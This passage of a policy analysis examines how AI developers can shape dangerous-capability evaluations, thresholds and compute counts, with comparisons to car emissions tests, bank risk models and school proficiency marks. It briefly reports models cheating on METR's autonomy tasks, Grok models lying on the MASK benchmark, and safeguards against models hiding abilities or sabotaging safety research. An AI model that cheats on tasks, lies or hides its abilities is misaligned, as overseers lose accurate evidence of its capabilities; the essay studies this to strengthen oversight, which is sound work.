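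METR normally counts cheating as failure, so it did not pick the rule to suit this model. It did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because its suite has too few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

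Developers running their own tests could choose a scoring rule after seeing all three figures. They could also influence the result earlier through the wording of prompts and instructions, which METR believes affects how often a model cheats. If cheating counts as failure, a prompt that encourages it will lower the score.

### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers keep training a model while others test it, so a result may describe a version that nobody ends up using. AISI tests hacking ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. The model did not complete a second simulation, which involves an industrial control system.

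A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model completed the network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. If duties began when a model could complete the network attack at least half the time, they would have applied to the newer version but not to the one tested in April.

The difference between three and six successes could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, the newer one would get at least six of those successes about 18% of the time. The industrial simulation is better evidence of a real improvement, because no model had completed it before.

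Other choices could have hidden the ability. If the true success rate was 30%, a tester who made only three attempts in April might well have reported that Mythos Preview couldn't complete the network attack. A tester with a budget of 10 million tokens would almost certainly have reported the same, because AISI found that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### Fuel tests for European cars

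European car tests provide a much longer record of how companies use their freedom over test conditions. Volkswagen's software was illegal, but carmakers could also lower their cars' official fuel consumption figures in ways the rules did not forbid.

Until 2017, new car models went through a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes how carmakers prepared for it. They removed optional equipment to save weight. Before the coast-down test, which measures air resistance, they taped over seams in the bodywork, took off side mirrors and roof racks, and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to be especially efficient at the speeds used in the test.

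A low result became much more valuable after 2007, when the EU announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of each carmaker's new cars. Emissions depend directly on fuel consumption, so the same test measured both. No carmaker met the limit at the time, and without changes they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries also began to base car taxes on the official values.

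Reynaert and Sallee compared those values with fuel-card records from more than 250,000 Dutch drivers. The gap between test and road results was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, but averaged more than 50% for 2014 models. They estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the policy began was false. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, found a similar trend across several countries. Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* reports the ICCT's finding that the average gap had reached 42%, more than four times the 2001 level.

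Most of the Dutch drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than others. That could inflate the gap in every year, but it does not easily explain why the gap grew. A little of the growth arises because the gap is a percentage of the car's rated consumption. If air conditioning and traffic add one litre per 100 km, the gap is 14% for a car rated at seven litres and 20% for one rated at five. This is much too small an effect to explain a gap of more than 50%.

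The timing is the best evidence that carmakers acted strategically. They had advertised the same test values for about a decade before the limits, so they already had some reason to want good results. Yet the gap widened sharply only when the values began to determine fines and taxes, and it did so at every major carmaker.

### Who gained from the lower test values

Reynaert and Sallee conclude that car buyers gained overall from the gaming, even though they paid more for fuel than the official figures suggested. Meeting the limits honestly would have raised costs and pushed people towards cars they liked less. Gaming the test saved carmakers much of that cost, and competition led them to pass on part of the saving through lower prices. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, this benefit was often about ten times as large as the loss from choosing a car based on false information.

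That calculation leaves out climate damage. Reynaert and Sallee value the emission cuts that did not happen at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, assuming a ton of carbon does $40 of damage. They also find that the limits roughly tripled what a single carmaker could gain by gaming the test while its competitors were honest.

AI customers could be in a similar position. If a developer avoids safety duties by testing lightly, its customers may get a model sooner or more cheaply, while other people bear most of the risk. A regulator should therefore not count on customers to complain.

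### What the new test and on-road data changed

In 2017 the EU introduced a more realistic test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicle Test Procedure. Using fuel records for cars registered in Germany, ICCT found that the switch cut the gap in 2018 from 33% to 8%. Part of that drop may have been artificial, because carmakers had a reason to inflate the first results of the new test to ease later targets.

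The gap soon began to grow again. ICCT had warned that "new loopholes" might cause this, Auto Express reports. By 2022 the gap had reached 14%, according to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. ACEA, the carmakers' association, objected that ICCT's data were not fully representative and that official data did not yet go back far enough to show a trend. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024) found that official emissions of combustion and hybrid cars fell by 19.5% from 2009 to 2022, but emissions on the road fell by only 5.8%.

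The official data come from meters that new cars have had to carry since 2021. The first results covered 617,194 cars registered that year. CarExpert reports that petrol cars emitted 23.7% more CO₂ than their official values and diesel cars 18.1% more, a gap the Commission described as half the size of the gap under the old test. CleanTechnica (2024) explains that the Commission had expected some difference because a laboratory cannot fully reproduce traffic, weather, air conditioning and driving style. But those factors do not obviously get worse each year, and the Government of the Netherlands (2025) found the gap for petrol and diesel cars growing again from 2022.

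Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel, have by far the largest gap between official and on-road emissions. TNW's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* describes how the campaign group Transport & Environment analysed meter data from 220,000 cars registered in 2024. The cars emitted an average of 145 grams of CO₂ per kilometre on the road, compared with an official figure of 24. For cars registered in 2023, the figures were 138 and 28.

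This gap comes largely from an assumption in the scoring. The official value assumes that drivers cover a certain share of their distance on battery power, and they evidently cover much less. The EU corrected the formula in 2025, after these cars were registered, and plans another correction for 2027. According to New Mobility News (2026), a draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. Carmakers could benefit from the formula without taping up any cars, which gives them a reason to defend it, and they want the 2027 correction cancelled.

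The new test narrowed the gap without closing it, and the meters let the authorities see how large it still is. For AI, the closest equivalent would be to compare a developer's pre-release results with the best results that users and outside testers get after release.

### Telling thrift from strategy

AI developers can leave a large elicitation gap without meaning to understate a model's capabilities, because testers can always try another prompt, tool or round of training. Google DeepMind acknowledges that there is "no clear boundary" to how much testers should do.

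Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, accept that full elicitation is difficult but object that developers' safety plans assume, without saying so, that a model is probably safe if evaluators can't get it to perform well. They would require developers to state that assumption and justify it to outside experts. They think developers might be able to justify it for misuse, especially if testers have better access to the model than the public does, but they see no current way to justify it for harm that a model might do on its own.

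Cost is a better excuse for limiting some tests than others. In AISI's hacking tests, an attempt with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 each, 59 attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $42,000. Building good tools also takes skilled staff, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model can't plausibly blame computing costs for stopping after three attempts. The excuse is much more convincing for a laboratory trial in which volunteers work with a model for weeks.

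What the developer knew when it stopped the test also matters. Stopping was reasonable if the success rate had levelled off as the budget grew, but if the rate was still rising, the developer knew that the reported score was too low. AISI is using this idea to develop "minimum informative budgets", by checking whether more computing still lets a model solve harder tasks.

Researchers could also retest models from before and after a duty takes effect, to look for a change in timing like the one in the car data. A wider gap afterwards would not be enough to show that developers were acting strategically. Newer models gain more from large budgets, so the gap could widen even if developers tested them just as hard as before. Researchers would need to compare tests that can trigger duties with similar tests that can't. If the gap widened only on the tests that can trigger duties, neither the newer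 models' larger gains nor a general shortage of money would easily explain it.

Such a comparison requires knowing the token limits, tools and number of attempts behind each published score. Some organisations now report these limits, but in March 2026 AISI found that the practice was not yet consistent.

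## Choosing the measure and the pass mark

A developer can run a test with full effort and still influence the outcome by deciding what the test is taken to measure and what score crosses the threshold. Safety frameworks tend to state capability thresholds in words, such as "significant help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon". No test measures that directly, so somebody has to translate the phrase into a test score.

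### From a phrase to a number

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. A model reaches the second of the framework's three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each new model with whatever was available on release day, including the previous model, a series of small improvements might never count as meaningful.

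"Meaningful" also needs a numerical definition. Suppose novices complete a laboratory task 2% of the time without a model and 6% with one. The model has tripled their success rate but added only four percentage points. That would cross a threshold of doubling the rate but fall well short of a threshold of adding ten points.

Nobody can responsibly ask novices to make a pathogen, so developers mostly rely on a proxy, typically a written exam about laboratory work. A proxy is easier to measure and should rise and fall with the real danger. The developer then has to choose a pass mark, often based on how well people do on the same exam, and decide how to combine several results. Reasonable people could choose either option in each row below.

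| Decision | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a novice | A biology graduate | Someone with no scientific training |
| What the help is compared with | The tools of 2021 | Today's search engines and AI models |
| What the proxy tests | Rescuing a failed virology experiment | Finding a mistake in written instructions |
| Where the cut-off lies | The average expert's score | The average novice's score |
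| How results combine | Any one score above its cut-off is enough | The average has to be above |

OpenAI fixes score levels in advance, but it treats reaching one only as a sign that a model may have crossed the threshold. It then considers other evidence, such as tests by human experts, and makes a "holistic judgment". This protects the company from acting on a bad test, but outsiders who know the score and the cut-off can't be sure what it will conclude.

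### One model on both sides of the line

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025. With its safeguards removed, the model beat human experts on one biology benchmark and fell far short of them on another, according to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). The last column shows cut-offs that xAI (2025) had offered as examples in a draft framework that February.

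| Benchmark | Task | Model | Human experts | Draft cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshoot virology experiments | 28.7% | 22.1% | 15% |
| BioLP-bench | Find the mistake in a laboratory protocol | 19.9% | 38.4% | 20% |
| WMDP-Bio | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 72.0% | 61% | 65% |

If the threshold is expert performance, the model is above it on VCT and below it on BioLP-bench. The draft cut-offs give the same split, though the model misses the one for BioLP-bench by only a tenth of a point. Averaging doesn't help much, because the result depends on which benchmarks are included. The model reaches 130% of the expert score on VCT and 52% on BioLP-bench, for an average of 91%, which is below the threshold. Adding WMDP-Bio raises the average to almost exactly 100%.

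Either of the first two benchmarks is a sensible proxy. Experts wrote the VCT questions, which cover practical problems with viruses and so are close to the danger in question. BioLP-bench covers more ordinary laboratory work, but it requires open-ended answers, which are harder to guess. The comparisons are rough, though, because xAI used only the VCT questions without images, while the expert score comes from a set that includes them. The draft cut-offs were probably meant to limit what a model would do with its safeguards on.

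xAI did not use any of these lines to reach its conclusion. It judged that the model did not meaningfully change the risks because it was weaker than Grok 4, which was already on the market. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the reference point for hacking was the competition: the model did not exceed the current frontier, so xAI did not believe it substantially increased the risk. Like the EU's relative standard, this mark rises whenever a rival improves.

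The written conclusion can also contradict the scores. xAI states in the same card that Grok 4.20 performs worse than humans on CloningScenarios, a benchmark about genetic cloning, but the card's table shows the model scoring 67% and humans 60%. The sentence closely matches one in the previous card, which reported a score of 46%, so this looks like careless copying.

### xAI's numerical cut-offs

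METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks. xAI's is an especially useful example because the company committed to specific numbers on a public benchmark.

The February draft had example cut-offs for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. xAI (2025) published the finished framework in August, which still named four public benchmarks for these abilities but set no cut-off for any of them. Its two numerical criteria for releasing a model were that the model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and that it lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally.

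| Model | Model card | Dishonesty on MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% (modified test) |
| Grok 4.5 | Mid-2026 | 0.67% (new grading) |
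| Grok 4.6 | Mid-2026 | 1.90% (new grading) |

Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the MASK limit six days after the date on the framework. xAI said the result was not a serious concern because people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risks it was supposed to guard against. The version on LessWrong adds that the criterion contained no exception for a model's intended use. Both objections seem right. If MASK is a poor proxy, exceeding the limit may have done little harm, but xAI had chosen both the proxy and the limit.

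Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports that Grok 4 Fast also fell on both sides of the limit, depending on whether it reasoned before answering. The 49% in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is too close to the limit to tell which side the model is on. If the figure is based on all 1,000 questions in the benchmark, chance alone gives a margin of about three points either way. xAI also published two results well over the limit, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide such results, although several results just under a limit might suggest that a company was adjusting its tests.

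Whether Grok 4.1 met the other criterion depended on the test conditions. Its input filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biology, which is under one in 20. When the requests included an attempt to trick the filter, it missed 20%. The framework did not specify which kind of request counts.

In December 2025, xAI revised the framework to comply with SB 53 and kept both numbers, so they became legally significant when the law took effect in January. The version xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June omits both numbers and no longer names its benchmarks. The decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

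xAI's stated reason is general: it may change its approach as it gains experience. The new version also follows the structure of the EU Code of Practice closely, and it adds a full risk assessment at least once a year and a new category for harmful manipulation. Grok 4.20 had passed the MASK limit comfortably in April, so xAI had no obvious need to escape that number. But the change has made it much harder for anyone to show that a test result breaches the framework. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, for instance, the company describes the model's biological knowledge as "sub-threshold" at 65.5% on VCT, nearly three times the expert score, and the card's biology section doesn't say what the threshold is.

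The same card introduced the new grading for MASK, which no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is sensible, but the drop from 27% to 0.67% could come from the model, the grading or both, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* applies the new grading only to Grok 4.5 and 4.6. A 50% limit would also do very little to constrain models that now score below 2% on the test.

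### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

A developer can avoid choosing a pass mark for a risk by no longer tracking it. In the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Each had a scale from low to critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three tracked categories, and persuasion is not among them.

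OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. On persuasion, the company pointed to its existing ban on using its products to manipulate political views. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called the change to persuasion the one big change he was definitely not okay with, because he had considered persuasion a strength of the first version that other companies' frameworks lacked. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

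OpenAI had rated earlier models, including o1 and GPT-4.5, as "medium" for persuasion. Under the first version, it could not release a model that was still "high" after safeguards, so the limit it removed was one level above those models' rating. This gave OpenAI a possible motive for removing the limit, but there is no public evidence that it expected its next model to reach "high".

Other developers moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind was adding harmful manipulation to its risk domains. OpenAI has since brought the category back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has to cover the risks listed in the EU Code. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and defines no tiers for manipulation, so there is still no level for a test result to reach. It argues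 that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before it. That may well be true of influence campaigns, which depend on what many users do over time, but this approach leaves nothing that could stop a release over manipulation risk.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for dropping its requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for a particular purpose, in the 2025 update to its framework. He was still glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

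### Keeping the threshold and changing the duty

Anthropic's best-known changes concern what happens after a model crosses a threshold. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, Anthropic narrowed those rules so that they no longer had to protect the model against theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle it. Anthropic described the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed, partly because many employees might have such access. There is no public information on whether Anthropic would have failed the earlier standard.

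Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The news site Semafor described the purpose as avoiding a slowdown in development, while the newsletter Transformer saw the change as the end of voluntary pauses. OpenAI had already reserved a related option in 2025. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the change does not increase the overall risk.

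These changes lower C, the cost of the duties in the earlier calculation. They give a developer less reason to manipulate a test, but only because less depends on the result.

### The SB 53 allegation against OpenAI

California's SB 53 was about a month old when the first public dispute under it over a safety framework arose. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity as a precaution. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke the law, saying that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

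OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the original documents did not look ambiguous to him.

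The model's autonomy is irrelevant on Calvin's reading but decisive on OpenAI's, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, who found that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

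A settled test would need to define how long "long-range" is, what success rate is enough and how to score attempts in which the model cheats. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how it scored cheating. The first Preparedness Framework made autonomy a tracked category with its own scale, but the second moved long-range autonomy to a list of research topics that have no scale.

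OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" level in cybersecurity, but it applied the cyber safeguards anyway. For autonomy, it left out the extra safeguards because the model had not demonstrated the ability. It may have had better evidence on autonomy, but outsiders can't check this without an agreed test.

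California's attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked, so the allegation is unproven. But OpenAI did publish its narrower reading together with the model that benefited from it.

### Banks that model their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that they can absorb losses. Riskier loans require more capital, which is expensive. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks can estimate the risk of their loans with their own statistical models if the supervisor approves. A lower estimate reduces the amount of capital a bank must have.

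In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied this change with data on individual German loans. Because banks adopted the new approach in stages, the economists could compare loans under it with loans still under the older rules. The banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual ones. Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often but required less capital.

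The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about risks missing from the figures they used for regulation. The models' errors therefore don't seem to be just bad luck from the financial crisis, which began soon after the reform.

In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos held the true risk constant by comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrower. In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the borrower's probability of default. Banks with less capital gave systematically lower estimates. Across a portfolio, the difference could reach one percentage point, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third.

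*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines how banks report their trading risk. Each bank reports an estimate of the daily loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three times a year. When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded this estimate more often in the following quarter, so it had evidently underreported its risk. Underreporting was especially common when the whole financial system was under stress.

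In both American lending and trading, the bias grew when banks had more to gain from it, which is hard to explain as honest modelling error. It occurred even though supervisors reviewed the models. Economists could detect it by comparing banks' estimates with actual defaults and trading losses. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes to check their estimates against. The shared-loan comparison is easier to copy. Several developers could apply their own measures and pass marks to the same model, and a regulator could see whose were consistently the most lenient.

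### States that set their own proficiency marks

In American education, the test was often sound, but the pass mark largely determined whether schools met their targets. The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, required states to bring all pupils to a "proficient" level in reading and mathematics by 2014. Schools that missed annual targets faced sanctions. But each state chose its own test and decided what score counted as proficient.

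The National Center for Education Statistics, a federal agency, compares these marks using a national test taken by samples of pupils in every state. If 70% of pupils in the sampled schools reach the state's mark, the agency finds the national test score that 70% of the state's pupils reach and treats it as equivalent to the state's mark.

For fourth-grade reading in 2005, the equivalents ranged from 161 in Mississippi to 234 in Massachusetts. The national test's levels were 208 for "basic" and 238 for "proficient". In Mississippi, 89% of pupils were proficient by the state's mark and 18% by the national one. The national mark is deliberately demanding, so a gap alone doesn't show that a state's mark was too low. But the difficulty of the national mark can't explain the 73-point difference between Mississippi and Massachusetts.

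Such differences are weak evidence of motive, because a state may have set a low mark for reasons unrelated to the law. Changes to the marks are better evidence. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the agency had found 15 states that lowered a mark between 2005 and 2007 and eight that raised one. These counts are less conclusive than they sound, because if states were equally likely to move in either direction, at least 15 of 23 changes would be reductions about one time in ten. Many states later set much higher marks, but by then the government had waived some of the sanctions and states had begun to adopt common standards, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

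### Telling correction from convenience

Developers have a good argument for changing their thresholds. xAI's draft suggested a cut-off of 65% on WMDP-Bio when GPT-4 already scored 82%, and Grok 4.5 scores 91%. That cut-off, if applied to models without safeguards, would trigger duties for nearly every capable model, including many that pose little danger. Holding companies to their first thresholds would also punish those that publish specific numbers, so companies would be safest publishing none.

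As with a switch to a harder test, a change is easier to defend if the company made it before it knew how its new model would score. But new evidence that a test is bad can also emerge after the company knows the score.

The direction of a single change reveals little, but if honest corrections were equally likely to make a framework stricter or more lenient, five lenient changes in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. That assumption may be unfair to developers, since a framework written cautiously at first could reasonably loosen as evidence accumulates. A company loosening its framework for that reason would presumably cite the evidence. "We may change our approach as we learn" could explain any change, whereas xAI identified a specific flaw that others can check when it explained the new MASK grading.

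If xAI had published Grok 4.5's result under both gradings, readers could see how much the correction changed it. For a threshold defined in words, such as OpenAI's on autonomy, the equivalent would be to list which past models each interpretation covers, before the next release depends on the answer.

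## Staying below countable limits: compute, size and eligibility

If developers can influence a test result, regulators might prefer thresholds based on something they can count, such as training compute, employees or revenue. These leave less room for judgement, but companies and officials have found ways around them too. A developer could respond to a compute threshold by training a smaller, weaker model, which would be less dangerous. It could also get the same abilities out of less compute, or leave part of the compute out of its figures, and neither would make the model less dangerous.

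### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is currently the best quantity for deciding which models deserve a closer look. One main reason is that developers can't easily manipulate it. A developer may be able to lower a benchmark score without making the model much less capable, but with a given architecture and training method, cutting compute makes the model worse. Heim and Koessler rate the difficulty of circumvention as "high" for compute thresholds and "low to medium" for capability evaluations, partly because companies may choose strategically which evaluations to run.

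Outsiders can also check compute without learning about a model's design or data. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its theoretical maximum performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so reaching 10²⁵ operations in that time would take more than 50,000 of these chips. A developer would struggle to hide a project of that size from its supplier.

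Compute thresholds also tend to spare small companies. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. This protection fades because the computing a dollar buys doubles roughly every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of reaching a fixed threshold falls by 90% in about seven years.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a rough proxy for danger, so they too would use it as a first filter and let evaluations help decide which safeguards a model needs. A developer then couldn't avoid examination by choosing easy tests, but it could still use them to influence the result.

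### More capability for the same compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that could produce a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. It discusses the EU AI Act and the now-rescinded US Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Proposed fix |
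|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | A detectable general improvement from about 15% extra compute | Count fine-tuning above 15% of the original compute |
| Model reuse | Uses an existing "teacher" model to train a new one | Up to 10 times less training compute | Divide the threshold by 10, or cover every model whose teacher is above it |
| Model expansion | Adds untrained parts to a trained model | 20% to 76% less training compute | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for such models |
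| More inference compute | Lets the finished model compute for longer on each request | 100 to 1,000 times more per request can replace about 100 times more training | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

The 15% figure comes from published data on how a model's prediction error falls as compute grows. Pistillo and Villalobos put the random variation in that error at about 1%, so they look for a 2% improvement before concluding that the model has changed. Under the scaling law they use, that takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. A 15% threshold would exclude most ordinary fine-tuning, which typically uses less than 1% of the original compute. This matters for enforcement because the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

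Model reuse is harder to deal with. A company could train a large teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a smaller model that learned from it. The rules could cover every model whose teacher is above the threshold, but that would close this gap only if the authority knew the teacher existed.

A model that computes for longer costs more every time someone uses it. That would discourage a company with millions of customers from relying on inference compute, but perhaps not one that wants a few very good answers. How much training compute inference can replace also depends on the task. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more compute per request replaces 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

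These fixes lose part of compute's appeal. To decide that a reused model should face a threshold ten times lower, somebody has to compare its performance with that of a model trained from scratch, and the result depends on which benchmarks they use. If a regulator set one discount for all reused models, the choice of benchmarks would matter only once, instead of every time a developer reported a model. But that discount would be too harsh for some models and too generous for others.

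### How the EU counts compute

EU rules already close part of the fine-tuning gap. A recital of the AI Act counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took little compute and companies repeat it many times. Their position has become harder to defend because developers have begun to use much more compute for training after pre-training.

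The recital covers the other techniques less well. If a teacher model writes the training data for a new model, the compute used to write that data should count, but the recital doesn't mention the compute that trained the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos also found nothing in the Act that counts inference compute used after release.

The Commission's guidelines accept two ways of estimating the total, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. A provider can track its use of chips or work from the model's architecture. In their usual simple forms, the two calculations are:

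compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 29 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed, the total is just over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but a developer that assumes 38% will calculate 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below it.

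A developer that trains close to the threshold therefore has some freedom even with a countable measure. But an assumption can change the total only by a limited amount, and the second formula provides a check. It gives 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, whatever speed the chips achieved. The developer could hide a large overrun only by misstating facts that its own records could disprove.

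### A biology model below the line

Some models stay below a compute threshold without anyone trying to keep them there. One example is ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared its abilities with seven steps that lead from intending a biological attack to carrying it out. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier. They call this judgement subjective and cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger.

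The paper gives ESM3's training compute as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of the EU threshold. It attributes this figure, probably by mistake, to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The formula above gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for a model of that size trained on 771 billion tokens, so the higher figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download, is more than a thousand times below the threshold.

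Lowering the threshold wouldn't be enough to bring ESM3 into the systemic-risk class, because a model has to count as general-purpose first. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the main sign that a model is general-purpose is that it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 produces proteins instead. The Commission can designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and its criteria for doing so mention biological sequences, but Qureshi and colleagues conclude that it can't designate ESM3 because the model doesn't meet the definition of general-purpose.

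Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a separate threshold low enough to catch them could cover a great many developers. The link between compute and ability is also less well established for these tools. For a model like ESM3, a capability test may be the only useful trigger, even though it leaves developers room to choose the test.

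### Microsoft's proposed alternative

At least one large company has asked for capability tests to play a bigger part. The request appears in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a three-page paper that carries no company name. Germany's public lobbying register identifies the author as Microsoft. The entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), records that Microsoft Deutschland GmbH sent the paper to the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy on 23 June 2025.

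Microsoft supported compute as an imperfect indicator "for now" but called capability evaluations the best metric. It acknowledged that benchmarks alone could not yet provide legal certainty, because models quickly reach the top scores, new benchmarks keep replacing old ones, and there are no standard methods. It therefore asked for a capabilities-based approach as an optional alternative to compute thresholds. It also asked the Commission to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and to stop counting compute used for synthetic data, arguing that developers can't isolate the part that ends up in training.

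The paper also objected to a rule in the Commission's draft that would add a modification's compute to the original model's. Microsoft warned that developers might avoid minor safety modifications to stay below the threshold. For example, a company with a model at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might skip a round of safety training that needed another 2 × 10²³. This is a fair criticism of a fixed threshold, but an exemption for safety training would address the problem more directly than a higher threshold.

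Microsoft's proposal for modified models would have given companies more influence over whether those models qualified for an exemption. A draft of the Code of Practice would have exempted a modified version of an already assessed model from repeating some safety measures if, among other conditions, it did not outscore the original on any leading benchmark of general capability. Microsoft wanted to require only that it score no higher in a majority of relevant categories, and suggested six. A modified model could then meet the benchmark condition despite outscoring the original in both software engineering and autonomy, if it scored no higher in the other four. The draft's other conditions might still have excluded it, since they covered modifications that could be expected to raise general capabilities.

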